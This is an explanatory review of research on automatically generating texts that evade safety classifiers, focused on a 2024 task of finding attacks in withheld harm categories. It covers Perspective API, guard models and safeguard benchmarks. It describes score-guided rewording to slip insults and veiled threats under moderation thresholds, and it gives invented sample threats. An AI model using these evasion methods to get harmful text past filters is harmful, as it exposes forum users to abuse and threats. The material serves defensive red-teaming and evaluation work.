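# Automated discovery of attacks on safety classifiers in harm categories withheld from the examples

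## Safety classifiers, harm categories and evasion

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that labels a text harmful or acceptable. News sites and social networks use these models to check readers' comments, and chatbot companies use them to check what users type and what the chatbot answers. Some harmful texts get past them, so researchers have written programs that search for such texts, so that developers can fix a gap before someone exploits it. Most of these programs return variations on harms the developers already know about. *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers* (Lal, Lahoti and colleagues, 2024) sets a harder task, in which a program receives examples of some kinds of harmful text and must write a different kind that the classifier misses.

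### From score to decision

Developers train a safety classifier on texts that people have labelled, adjusting the model until harmful texts tend to score high and acceptable ones low. The trained model then gives each new text a score, usually between 0 and 1. The site's operator chooses a threshold and treats texts that score at or above it as harmful, either hiding them or sending them to a moderator.

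A false positive is a harmless text that scores above the threshold. For example, early versions of Perspective API, a widely used classifier from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, gave high toxicity scores to sentences in which a man simply says he is gay (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026, *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*). An attacker wants a false negative, which is a harmful text that scores below the threshold.

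Suppose a forum removes every comment that its classifier scores at 0.70 or higher (the numbers here are invented). A reader writes "You are an idiot and nobody wants you here", which scores 0.91 and is removed. The reader then writes "I do wonder who reads your comments and thinks, yes, more of this." The second comment is still an insult, but it scores 0.68 and stays up. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 would catch it, but would also remove a harmless complaint about an idiotic refereeing decision that scored 0.66.

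Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and it helps only while harmful texts still score higher than harmless ones. Researchers often measure that ordering with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If an attack lowers a harmful text's score to the level of ordinary small talk, no threshold will separate the two.

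Thresholds are also often chosen ad hoc. Hartmann and colleagues, who surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, describe ad hoc thresholds, such as 0.7, that often went unreported. A score of 0.7 does not mean that seven in ten such comments are harmful, because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection that was half toxic, unlike any real forum. The choice of threshold can greatly change how many texts count as unsafe. In the benchmark from *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), which draws largely on texts with Perspective scores attached, 90.6% of samples count as unsafe at a threshold of 0.3, compared with 24.5% at 0.7.

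### Where harm categories come from

"Harmful" covers many kinds of content, so most classifiers come with a list of harm categories, such as threat or insult. Someone has to choose those categories, and the classifier learns them from the forms that human raters fill in.

The main experiment on the discovery task uses CivilComments, a dataset drawn from Civil Comments, a commenting plug-in for independent news sites. When the plug-in shut down in 2017, its owners released an archive of public comments written between 2015 and 2017 on about 50 English-language sites, and Jigsaw then paid for labels. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) reports that raters chose among "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic", and answered further questions about subtypes of toxicity. The raters did not see the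 comment to which the text was replying. According to the catalogue of the TensorFlow software library, the dataset stores each label as the fraction of raters who chose it, so researchers who need a yes-or-no label have to choose a threshold. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), for instance, uses the majority view of the raters, usually up to ten per comment.

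A harm with no question of its own on the form can therefore still enter the data through the general question about toxicity, but without a specific label. Nobody can later count examples of that harm or check whether the classifier handles them well.

Lal and colleagues used the CivilComments validation set, which developers keep out of training. It holds 97,320 comments, of which 7,671 are toxic. The five category labels break down as follows, with percentages calculated from their counts.

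| Category | Toxic comments | Share of all toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Insult | 5,769 | 75.2% |
| Identity attack | 664 | 8.7% |
| Obscene | 525 | 6.8% |
| Threat | 224 | 2.9% |
| Sexually explicit | 201 | 2.6% |

Insults far outnumber every other category. A classifier that missed every threat in this set could still catch 97% of the toxic comments, so a high overall detection rate doesn't rule out missing a whole category. The five category counts add up to only 7,383, and one comment can carry several labels, so at least 288 toxic comments carry none of the five. Split votes would produce this result. If seven out of ten raters call a comment toxic, but four of them see an insult and three see a threat, neither category reaches a majority.

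Harm categories vary between datasets and models. Jigsaw's earlier dataset, built from Wikipedia discussion pages, has no label for sexually explicit text. Among the 14 open models that Harsh and colleagues compared, Google's ShieldGemma has four categories and NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety has 23. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticise organisations for inventing such lists without reference to any standard. They extracted over 400 risk categories and more than 1,000 rules from more than 150 published safety policies in areas such as finance, law and social media. They note that categories with the same name can also cover different things. For example, a privacy violation in a personnel department differs from one on a social network.

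### New wording and new categories

A safety classifier can miss a reworded version of a harm it was trained on, or a kind of harm that was absent from its training data. For example, someone who wants to get the mild insult "Only a fool would vote for this budget" past a classifier might instead write "Whoever votes for this budget must have slept through arithmetic." This removes the tell-tale word but keeps the insult. If the classifier misses the second version, it has a gap inside a category that its developers already know about. The writer could also switch to a threat, such as "We know where the people who voted for this budget park their cars." For a classifier trained on insults but no threats, this is a new category of harm, and no collection of reworded insults would have prepared the developers for it.

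Gaps of the first kind can be wide. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97.

Whether an attack falls into a new harm category is separate from whether it evades the classifier. Lal and colleagues illustrate this with three rewritings of one comment. The first evades the classifier but stays in the original category. The second moves into obscenity, but so bluntly that the classifier would probably catch it. Only the third both changes category and evades the classifier. The example also shows that the boundary between categories is unclear. Lal and colleagues label the original comment an identity attack in one place, but elsewhere they present the third rewriting as a success because it has become an identity attack. They concede that what counts as a separate category is subjective.

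A deployed classifier can face new harm categories for several reasons. The clearest is a change of policy. When a forum bans the posting of private photographs, it creates a new category even though what people post hasn't changed. Policies can also become more permissive. Hartmann and colleagues note that platforms have loosened their content rules since 2024, so detections that used to be correct become false positives.

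News events can also create a need for new harm categories. An epidemic, for example, can make false medical advice an urgent problem for a site that had never needed a rule about it. Harsh and colleagues include health misinformation among their eight categories. CivilComments, whose comments end in 2017, has no such label.

A new slur is harder to categorize. It is arguably an old identity attack in new wording if it targets a group that the training data already covers, but a new target or accusation would put it in a new category on a more finely divided list. The classifier has not seen the word in either case, and Hartmann and colleagues regard the steady change in slurs and coded language as a good reason to retrain such models.

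Developers usually learn of these gaps late. Lal and colleagues write that developers can currently pay people to attack the classifier, which is expensive, or collect its failures after release, when users have already encountered them. Their task is meant to find the gaps before either method would.

### Attacking a classifier from outside

An automated attack starts from a seed, an existing harmful text. A generator turns the seed into one or more candidate attacks. The generator may be a simple program that swaps words for synonyms or a large language model that rewrites the whole text. A candidate that causes the classifier to err is an adversarial example. The candidate must still be harmful, because a classifier that accepts an insult rewritten as a compliment has not made an error.

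Lal and colleagues assume black-box access. The attacker can send the classifier unlimited texts and read its outputs, but cannot see the model's architecture or its gradients, which would show how to change a text to lower its score fastest. An outsider with an account on a commercial service has much the same access. If the service returns a score rather than only a verdict, the attacker can still tell which rewordings help. When one lowers the score from 0.91 to 0.80, for example, the attacker can keep it and continue from there.

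### Perspective API

The attacks in the main experiment had to fool the toxicity model of Perspective API, a service that Jigsaw launched in 2017 and offered free of charge. A program sends the service a short text and receives a score. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive someone out of the conversation. The service also scores text for severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit content, and it covers 18 languages. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, for clients that included the *New York Times*.

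Perspective's categories closely match those of CivilComments because Borkan and colleagues had their raters follow Perspective's published guidelines. When an attack starts from CivilComments and targets Perspective, the labels and the classifier therefore share a definition of toxicity, which makes misses harder to attribute to a difference in definition.

Perspective is free, but Hartmann and colleagues give good reasons to doubt Lal and colleagues' claim that it is also "reproducible". Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a public log of changes, and results changed when it did. When researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, leaving 49% fewer toxic prompts than before. An attack success rate against Perspective therefore depends on when it was measured.

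Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service, after which nobody can repeat the experiment on its original target. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February 2026 and offers clients no direct help with moving elsewhere. It says that AI capabilities have evolved and that demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen.

### What does the work now

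Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on three datasets that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's notion of toxicity. It covers seven languages instead of 18. OpenAI runs a free moderation service with a fixed list of thirteen categories. Hartmann and colleagues object that this service recreates the old dependence, because OpenAI can change the model without changing its name.

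Much of the recent development has gone into guard models, safety classifiers that screen what goes into or comes out of a chatbot. Most are language models, such as ShieldGemma, Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen Guard. Some read a written policy along with each text, so an operator can change the definition of harm without retraining the model. Microsoft and Amazon sell comparable services. Forum operators are also considering general-purpose language models for screening. Users who have heard of the closure ask about them in the thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, on the support site of the forum software Discourse.

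These systems differ widely in what they let through. Harsh and colleagues measured recall, the share of harmful texts that a model catches, which ranged from 84% for Qwen Guard down to 16% for a small model specialised in hate speech. Size did not help much, since the largest of the 14 models, with 20 billion parameters, caught only 25%. Threats were the hardest category, with an average recall of 43%. Kang and colleagues tested 19 guard models and services and also found that they generally leaned towards false negatives. Newer versions of Llama Guard covered more kinds of risk but did worse on some of the common ones, so adding categories to a model may weaken its detection of others.

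The low recall figures probably overstate how often guard models miss harmful text. In the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, 67,521 of the 79,331 samples were labelled by applying a threshold of 0.5 to Perspective scores, without human review. A guard model designed to tolerate swearing will appear to miss many harmful texts in such data. The five best models caught between 62% and 80% of the texts that Perspective labelled harmful, and between 86% and 95% of the harmful texts in the largest human-labelled portion. That portion contains different material, so the comparison is rough, but part of the apparent failure is probably disagreement with Perspective about what counts as harm.

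## The task of finding attacks in a withheld harm category

Lal and colleagues published their task in June 2024 in the proceedings of a workshop on trustworthy language processing. They define the task formally, but their experiments measure something slightly different.

### The definition

The task starts with a set of seed texts X and their correct labels Y. Each seed x has a label y(x), either harmful or acceptable. The target classifier f assigns one of these two labels to any text. The generator G turns a seed x into a new text u. The category judge D returns the set of harm categories it detects in a text, for example {insult} for the seed and {insult, threat} for the new text.

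Lal and colleagues set three conditions on u:

1. y(u) = y(x). The new text keeps the seed's label, so a harmful seed must produce a harmful text.
2. f(u) ≠ y(u). The target classifier gets the new text wrong.
3. D(u) ⊃ D(x). The new text's categories are a strict superset of the seed's, meaning all of the seed's categories and at least one more.

When the seed is harmful, a text that meets the first two conditions is a false negative. The first condition, label retention, prevents a generator from getting credit for harmless texts. The third rules out simple rewording.

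The attacker has black-box access to f, with unlimited queries but no gradients. The attacker can send the generator any instructions and seeds, but cannot read or change the generator's weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

The limit on the generator leaves fewer methods to compare against. Some earlier attack methods train a language model by rewarding it for producing the desired failures. This requires changing the model's weights, so Lal and colleagues exclude these methods. They exclude FLIRT for the same reason, but by their own description it learns from examples placed in the prompt, which does not require access to weights.

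In the experiments, the prompt-based methods used Google's language model PaLM 2 as the generator, with its safety filters switched off. PaLM 2 also served as the category judge. For each of the five categories, it was given the comment and a yes-or-no question such as "Does the comment contain a threat?" The prompts do not define the categories, so the judgments depend on how PaLM 2 interprets words like "threat".

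### Comparison with ordinary adversarial examples

Most research on adversarial examples studies a narrower task. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) describes the usual attack as a restricted, often small, change to an input that the model had handled correctly. In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a classifier rates the film review "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. After an attack replaces "Perfect" with "Spotless", the classifier rates the review as negative with 100% confidence.

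TextAttack is a software library that builds such attacks from four parts. A goal function checks whether the model has been fooled, a transformation generates changes such as synonym swaps, and a search method selects among them. A set of constraints limits how much the changed text may differ from the original, for instance in meaning.

Those constraints keep the original label correct. If "spotless" means roughly the same as "perfect", swapping one for the other leaves the review positive, and nobody has to reread it to check. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey of attacks that change individual words or characters, uses notation that gives the adversarial text the original's true label.

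In the discovery task, similarity to the seed is no longer evidence that an output is harmful, because a generator cannot turn an insult into a threat without changing what the text means. A person or another model has to read each output and decide whether it is harmful.

Even attacks designed to preserve meaning need to be checked. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether the changes made by two synonym attacks preserved the meaning of the text, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 meant "agree". The average ratings were 3.28 and 2.70. When they tightened the constraints on one of the attacks, TextFooler, to match human judgement, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

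Lal and colleagues ran their word-level baselines with the TextAttack library. These methods are at a disadvantage because they were designed to preserve meaning, while the new task rewards changing it.

### Withholding each category in turn

A judge can check generated texts only for harms that have been named, so Lal and colleagues use existing categories in a leave-one-category-out design. For each of the five CivilComments categories, they sample 25 comments that do not carry that label, give them to the generator as seeds, and count how many of the generated texts belong to the withheld category.

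The category is missing only from the seed examples. Perspective, the target classifier, has a separate score for threats, and PaLM 2's training data surely included threats.

The five batches probably differ in difficulty, because the categories differ so much in size. Lal and colleagues do not say how they drew the 25 comments. If they drew them at random from the toxic comments, about 19 of the 25 would be insults when threat is withheld. When insult is withheld, the pool shrinks from 7,671 toxic comments to 1,902, of which at least 288 carry none of the five labels. About four of the 25 seeds would then have no category, and any category the generator added to them would satisfy the superset condition.

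Some generators produce more texts than others, so Lal and colleagues compare them using samples of the same size. They draw 50 of a generator's texts, compute the measures, repeat this ten times, and report the mean and standard deviation. Each text in a draw accounts for two percentage points. The standard deviation reflects variation in which texts were drawn, but not how much the result would change with a different set of 25 seeds. With so few seeds, the choice of seeds could matter more.

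### The three measures

Adversarial success is the percentage of generated texts that the target classifier gets wrong. Dimensional diversity is the percentage that the category judge places in the withheld category. The joint rate, which Lal and colleagues label "Both", is the percentage that meets both criteria.

Suppose the withheld category is threat and a generator has produced ten texts from ten seeds, all of them insults about a football referee. The target classifier labels a text harmful if it scores 0.70 or higher. The texts and scores are invented.

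| No. | Generated text | Score | Fools the classifier? | Categories found by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The referee is a clown in shorts. | 0.88 | No | Insult |
| 2 | Has he considered a job that doesn't need eyes? | 0.41 | Yes | Insult |
| 3 | Whoever trained him owes the league an apology. | 0.35 | Yes | Insult |
| 4 | The referee had an off day. | 0.08 | Yes, if it counts as harmful | None |
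| 5 | Clown. Next week he goes in the pond. | 0.90 | No | Insult, threat |
| 6 | That idiot will regret showing up on Saturday. | 0.84 | No | Insult, threat |
| 7 | A man that blind should check his tyres before driving home. | 0.38 | Yes | Insult, threat |
| 8 | We know which car the referee drives. | 0.22 | Yes | Threat |
| 9 | He can't read a game, so let's hope he can read a warning. | 0.44 | Yes | Insult, threat |
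| 10 | What a useless referee. | 0.79 | No | Insult |

Six of the ten texts (2, 3, 4, 7, 8 and 9) score below 0.70, so adversarial success is 60%. The judge finds a threat in five (5, 6, 7, 8 and 9), so dimensional diversity is 50%. Texts 7, 8 and 9 are in both groups, so the joint rate is 30%.

The joint rate must be counted directly, because the other two figures only set limits on it. If 60% of the texts slip through and 50% are threats, the joint rate could be anywhere from 10%, if the two groups overlap as little as possible, to 50%, if every threat slips through. A generator can therefore do well on both separate measures while rarely producing threats that slip through. In the experiments, no joint rate reached 6%.

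### Where the measures depart from the definition

Text 8 is a threat with no insult in it. It counts towards the joint rate because the judge finds the withheld category, but it fails the superset condition because the seed's category is missing. Only texts 7 and 9 meet all three conditions of the definition, so the rate is 20% instead of 30%.

The looser count is closer to what a forum needs, because a missed threat is a gap in the classifier whether or not the writer is also rude. Lal and colleagues seem to agree, since they hope their method will "convert user comments from one labeled dimension to another". A converted comment would usually fail their superset condition, which requires an attack to keep the old categories. In their introduction they even ask that an attack be unrelated to any known type, which contradicts that condition.

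The condition makes more sense for whole collections, and Lal and colleagues also write it that way, as D(U) ⊃ D(X), where U is the set of all generated texts. Together, the attacks should then cover every category in the seeds and at least one more. That is a reasonable aim for a test collection, but a single threat among thousands of insults would satisfy it, so comparing generators still requires a percentage.

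The measure of diversity has another weakness, because it uses human raters' labels to identify seeds that lack the withheld category but uses PaLM 2 to identify outputs that contain it. If PaLM 2 classifies a seed as a threat when most raters did not, a generator could return that seed unchanged and be credited with a new category.

#### Texts that are no longer harmful

Text 4 is a harmless remark that the classifier rightly accepts. It counts as an adversarial success only on the assumption that everything made from a harmful seed is harmful. Without that assumption, adversarial success falls from 60% to 50%.

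Lal and colleagues do not describe any check that the generated comments are still toxic. They instruct the generator to keep the comment toxic and then count its outputs as toxic. One output, which they present as a failed attack, only replaces a swear word with "insane". They consider it a failure because it stays in the old category, but it is also debatable whether the milder version is still toxic. The joint rate is less vulnerable to this error than adversarial success because it includes a text only if the judge has found a specific kind of harm in it, though this protection depends on the judge's accuracy.

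Loose criteria of this sort are common in red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming language models. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate and only 11 measured the diversity of the attacks. Five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave no definition.

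Wan and colleagues also had eight automated evaluators grade the same 1,040 responses from two language models under one kind of attack. A human annotator judged the attack successful in 4.2% of one model's responses and 5.0% of the other's. The evaluators' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two evaluators disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. With only one annotator, the human figures are only a reference point. Still, joint rates in the discovery task are about as low, so a few disputed texts can change how generators rank.

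#### Seeds that the classifier already missed

The paper counts a success when the classifier mislabels the new text (f(u) ≠ y(u)). On their poster, Lal and colleagues instead require the classifier to give the seed and the new text different labels (f(x) ≠ f(u)). The two conditions agree when the classifier correctly labels the seed as harmful, because a different label for the new text must then be wrong.

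The paper's and the poster's formulas give different results when the classifier had already missed the seed. Suppose the insult behind text 9 had scored 0.55. The classifier then accepts both the seed and the rewriting, so text 9 is a success by the paper's formula and a failure by the poster's. Under the poster's formula, the joint rate drops from 30% to 20%, and if the superset condition also applies, only text 7 remains, at 10%. The poster's formula would also count a correct detection as an attack if the classifier missed the seed but caught the new text, because the two labels differ.

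The paper's formula is the better of the two, but it can overstate a generator's success, because copying a missed seed word for word would count as an adversarial success. The simplest remedy is to discard missed seeds before the attack begins. Morris and colleagues include this in their definition, which starts from inputs that the model predicts correctly. Lal and colleagues mention only category as a criterion for choosing seeds. They also do not report the threshold that turned Perspective's score into a yes-or-no verdict, so the number of seeds that Perspective had already missed is unknown.

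### BELLS and tests for safeguards

The discovery task tests attackers, while *BELLS* (Dorn, Variengien and colleagues, 2024) proposes a collection of tests for safeguards, which are programs that read the inputs and outputs of a system built on a language model and report problems. Guard models are one kind of safeguard. The tests are meant to show whether a safeguard would notice failures that its developers had never heard of, and they fall into three groups.

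Tests of established failures would reuse existing datasets on well-defined problems, such as toxic messages to chatbots, so buyers could compare products. Tests of emerging failures would be smaller and draw on recent research, online forums and vulnerability reports. Outside parties could keep some of these tests private so developers could not train on them. Some tests would move into the established group as they aged. Tests of next-generation architectures would cover systems that existing safeguards could not yet handle, such as language-model agents that take many actions in a row.

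BELLS defines novelty by date, whereas Lal and colleagues define it by category. In their talk *BELLS Future-Proofing Agent Supervision*, Dorn and Variengien (2024) sketched how a safeguard's accuracy might decline on failures that appear after its training, and called the drop a "generalization gap". The advantage of using dates is that the failures really were new to the safeguard's developers, but the tests expire because developers can train the next version on them.

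The 2024 proposal delivered one test, which belongs to the third of the three groups. Dorn and colleagues had a language model play text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 games whose scenes are annotated for lying, physical harm and other ethical violations. They recorded 200 playthroughs, instructing the model to behave well in half and badly in the other half. They then removed the instruction from each record, and the safeguard had to classify which one the model had received. Their own simple detector, which compared the harm in each playthrough with the average of 100 random players, scored 0.97 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. But it required replaying the same game many times, which an operator watching a real agent usually can't do.

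The project later turned to chatbots. OECD's *BELLS*, an undated catalogue entry, describes tests of programs that detect hallucinations and jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing a request so that a chatbot answers what it would normally refuse. According to the entry, the project tests whether a safeguard generalises to jailbreaks published after its release. This still separates attacks by date, but new jailbreaks often seek a familiar kind of harm, so a safeguard could pass without being tested on a new harm category.

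Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) then rebuilt the benchmark in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, acknowledging that the first version lacked a fully robust protocol and an exhaustive dataset. They replaced the three groups with a grid that grades each request by how harmful it is and how heavily it is disguised. The new benchmark covers 11 harm categories and only single messages to a chatbot. Results for undisguised harmful requests varied widely by category. GPT-4, when asked whether a request was harmful, caught every such request in three categories but only 30% of those for risky expert advice. LLM Guard, a specialised open-source product, caught no more than 3.3% in any category.

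The next version, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), compares 33 systems from 17 developers and now also compares their speed and cost. The best specialised products now match the best general-purpose models on harmful content without a jailbreak, with detection rates of 93% to 96%. The benchmark again uses a fixed list of 11 harm categories, and Waibl and colleagues state that it does not cover agents or multi-turn conversations. It therefore has no counterpart to the agent test, the only part of the original plan that Dorn and colleagues had built. By the standards of the 2024 proposal, both later versions mostly test for established failures.

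## Three views on preparing classifiers for new harms

Researchers differ on how to prepare a safety classifier for harm categories missing from its training data. Lal and colleagues want a program to search for the missing categories before users run into them. Other researchers rely on people to recognise and name new harms, with programs assisting them. A third group builds classifiers that apply a written policy, so covering a new category would require adding a sentence to the policy but no new attack data. The groups overlap. Preethi Lahoti, for example, co-wrote both the paper on the discovery task and a paper on testing guided by people.

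### Searching by machine

The first argument for machine search is that developers could run a generator before release and again each time the classifier changes. Lal and colleagues add that attacks on safety classifiers are "often innumerable", so no list written in advance could cover them all.

Their phrase refers to attacks, however, not to harm categories. People can word an insult in endless ways, but it is still one category. Kang and colleagues collected over 400 risk categories from published policies, a long but finite list. Supporters of machine search can answer that some organisation had already thought of every category on that list. The discovery task is about harms that no policy mentions yet, and nobody knows how many there are.

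Supporters also point to the drawbacks of human red-teaming. *AART* (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) describes several besides expense. Testers know only their own fields, they tire, and the work exposes them to harmful material. This exposure is hardest on testers from marginalised groups, whose experience makes them especially valuable. A team also can't easily reuse one product's tests for another with different users and risks.

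A generator can write the attacks, but people still have to do much of the reading. Lal and colleagues used PaLM 2 to judge the categories in their experiments, but they accept that the task needs either human evaluations or categories that people have labelled beforehand. They also warn that reading toxic text can harm annotators' mental well-being.

Their last argument is that "stronger attackers can evoke better defense". Developers would add the successful attacks to the training data with the correct label, and the retrained classifier would catch similar texts. Lal and colleagues sent their attacks to the Perspective API team for this purpose, but they don't report testing whether the retraining helped. They also acknowledge that people could use the same findings against platforms that rely on these classifiers.

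The low joint rates in their experiments do not rule out this approach, because text is easy to generate in large amounts. At a joint rate of 5%, a batch of 10,000 texts would contain about 500 attacks in the withheld category. These would be hard to pick out, because nobody can ask the category judge about a harm that has no name yet. A person may have to read the texts that the classifier accepted and notice that some are harmful in an unfamiliar way.

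### Asking people

A classifier's scores don't reveal the errors it makes with high confidence. If the threshold is 0.70, a moderator who checks borderline cases may catch a harmful comment scored at 0.68, but would have no reason to check one scored at 0.02. Researchers call these confident errors "unknown unknowns". *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) traces them to mismatches between the training data and the cases a model meets later. The paper's method guides the search for these errors, but it still needs an "oracle", an outside source of correct answers, because the model can't identify them itself.

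#### Paying people to beat the classifier

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) turned the search into a paid game. Its example is a firm that keeps advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains any. Suppose the firm's classifier correctly labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones. In a random sample of 20,000 pages, about 20 would be hateful and the classifier would miss one of them. The firm's staff would have to read all 20,000 pages to find that miss, and they would also come across about 1,000 false positives.

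The researchers instead asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to submit pages that the classifier would get wrong. Separate, trusted judges decided what each page contained. The first version worked badly because workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded. When the researchers added instant feedback from the classifier, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that it had flagged, which were much easier to find than hate speech it had missed. Some workers cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong.

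The final version had separate tasks for the two kinds of error, and the bonus rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. A worker could earn 50 cents for a hateful page that the classifier labeled harmless with full confidence, and much less for a borderline miss.

For hate speech, 27% of the submitted pages were errors, compared with 9% in a standard check where people inspect equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence scores. For a second classifier that detected adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%.

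These percentages overstate the game's advantage, because workers saw the classifier's verdict before they submitted a page and could drop their failed attempts, whereas the standard check counted every page. The severity of the errors is better evidence. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had been 100% confident that the page was harmless. The standard check mostly found pages that the classifier had only narrowly misclassified.

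Attenberg and colleagues also tested whether the errors the workers found followed patterns or were only isolated oddities. They trained a new model to tell the missed harmful pages from the wrongly flagged harmless ones, and it did well on examples it had not seen. This suggests that the errors followed patterns, because isolated oddities would have given the model little to learn. The model did poorly on the errors from the standard check, which suggests that the two methods find different weaknesses. The researchers mention hatred of dwarves and hatred of data miners as real but rare forms of hate speech that a classifier's builders might never think to include.

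Still, the workers were looking for hate speech, a category the researchers had already named. A worker who submitted a page of dangerous medical advice would have earned nothing, even if the classifier had passed it with high confidence. The experiment therefore shows that people can find neglected areas within a known category, but it only indirectly supports the claim that they can identify a new one.

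It does weaken the complaint about expense. The bonus for an error was at most 50 cents, although the researchers also had to find judges. Low pay also doesn't reduce the strain of searching for hate speech.

Later projects still relied on people to challenge models. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes a public contest Google ran in 2021, in which people used their intuition to find examples that models misclassify with confidence. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (2019) automates more of the work. A program first works out simple rules that approximate how a model reaches its confident predictions, and crowd workers then try to find examples that contradict them. For instance, if a rule classed every comment without swear words as acceptable, a worker might submit a politely worded threat.

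#### Letting people choose the concepts

AART, short for AI-assisted red-teaming, produces test prompts for products that generate text, not for classifiers. Developers first decide what to test, such as a policy on dangerous activities, the regions where the product will be available and the kinds of text it will write. A language model drafts a list of concepts for each of these. The developers prune the lists and decide how many examples of each concept to include. The model then combines the entries into prompts, such as a request for a press release about a certain crime in a certain country. Each prompt is labeled with the entries used to make it, so the developers can see what the collection covers.

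Radharapu and colleagues tried this on a hypothetical writing tool for users worldwide. They asked a PaLM model for 100 broad concepts of dangerous or illegal activity and left its answers unedited to show the range. The list included arson and tax evasion, but also circuses, horse racing and landfills. A separate list, of text types, contained a stray sentence introducing "a few additional examples". These lists support the researchers' view that human review is critical in real use.

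The resulting collection had 3,269 prompts. About 38% contained a keyword for one of the listed activities, compared with 21% for an earlier automated method that the researchers had adapted to the same product and at most 10% in each of four existing datasets. Keywords for regions appeared in 41% of the prompts, compared with less than 3% for every alternative.

This comparison was bound to favour AART, because the keywords came from the same lists that the researchers had fed into it, and the four datasets had been built for other purposes. The figures show that the model followed its instructions, but not how often the prompts made a product fail or whether the method would uncover a harm missing from the lists.

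Radharapu and colleagues want machines to handle common problems so that human testers can concentrate on rare ones, and they call human expertise "essential" for problems that their method, AART, misses. Lal and colleagues object that AART needs an expert each time developers add a new domain, even though machine search is supposed to remove that need.

Yet Lal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion after their experiments, writing that attack generators based on language models still "require significant human intervention" to be useful at scale. Their method, Discover-Adapt, picks a type of toxicity and then rewrites a comment to fit it, but it can also take its types from a list written by experts. The remaining disagreement is over whether better generators will reduce the need for people or people will still have to name the harms.

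#### Looking beyond preset categories

A preset list of harms can limit human testers as much as it limits a program. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025, revised 2026), Stelling, Murray and colleagues examined the documents in which 12 AI companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. These documents mostly cover a few named dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The researchers distinguish red-teaming that tests for such dangers from open-ended red-teaming, which looks for risks nobody has identified.

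To score well, a company had to commit to an open-ended search before releasing a model, explain what time, access and expertise the testers would have, and arrange a similar search by outsiders. Nine of the 12 companies scored 0% on this part of the review, and none scored above 10%. The highest scores went to Amazon, NVIDIA and the Emirati company G42, whose documents only hint at such a search. SaferAI, which carried out the review, had helped write G42's document.

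The scores measure published promises. For example, Anthropic's researchers had described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but the company received 0% because the reviewers considered only its then-current framework, which it has since replaced. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI included a team to look for new categories of risk and conceded that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". OpenAI had removed that commitment by the time of the review.

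The review offers only limited support for human search. Stelling and colleagues define red-teaming as work by experts, but they also accept other ways of finding new risks, including reviews of published research. They object to searching only within a fixed list, and a program that actually searched beyond its starting categories would satisfy that objection. They also study catastrophic risk, so their scores don't measure how forums handle abusive comments.

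### Writing a policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) argues that the usual way of building classifiers causes much of the difficulty in preparing them for new harms. People label thousands of texts according to a policy, and the classifier is trained on the labels without being given the policy, so it has to infer the rule from what the harmful examples have in common. When the policy changes, developers must gather new examples and train the model again.

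The two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, instead take a policy from the operator along with the text to be classified. The model reasons in writing about how the policy applies, then returns a verdict. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could write a policy on posts about cheating, and a shopping site could write one on fake reviews.

Suppose an epidemic begins and a forum's readers start advising one another to stop taking prescribed medicine. The operator would need many examples of such comments to train an ordinary classifier, when few exist. If the classifier were policy-conditioned, the operator could instead add the sentence "Do not tell other readers to stop prescribed treatment" and apply it to the next comment. OpenAI reports that its approach works especially well when a harm is new or developers have too few examples, though the announcement gives no separate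 results for those conditions.

A policy can also be broad enough to cover harms that nobody has listed. Perspective's general definition of toxicity is this broad, so the CivilComments raters could mark a comment as toxic without choosing a specific category. But a broad policy will catch more harmless text, and people will disagree about what it covers. OpenAI accepts some of these problems with Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which it based gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI often launches a new model under strict policies and adjusts them as it learns which risks are real.

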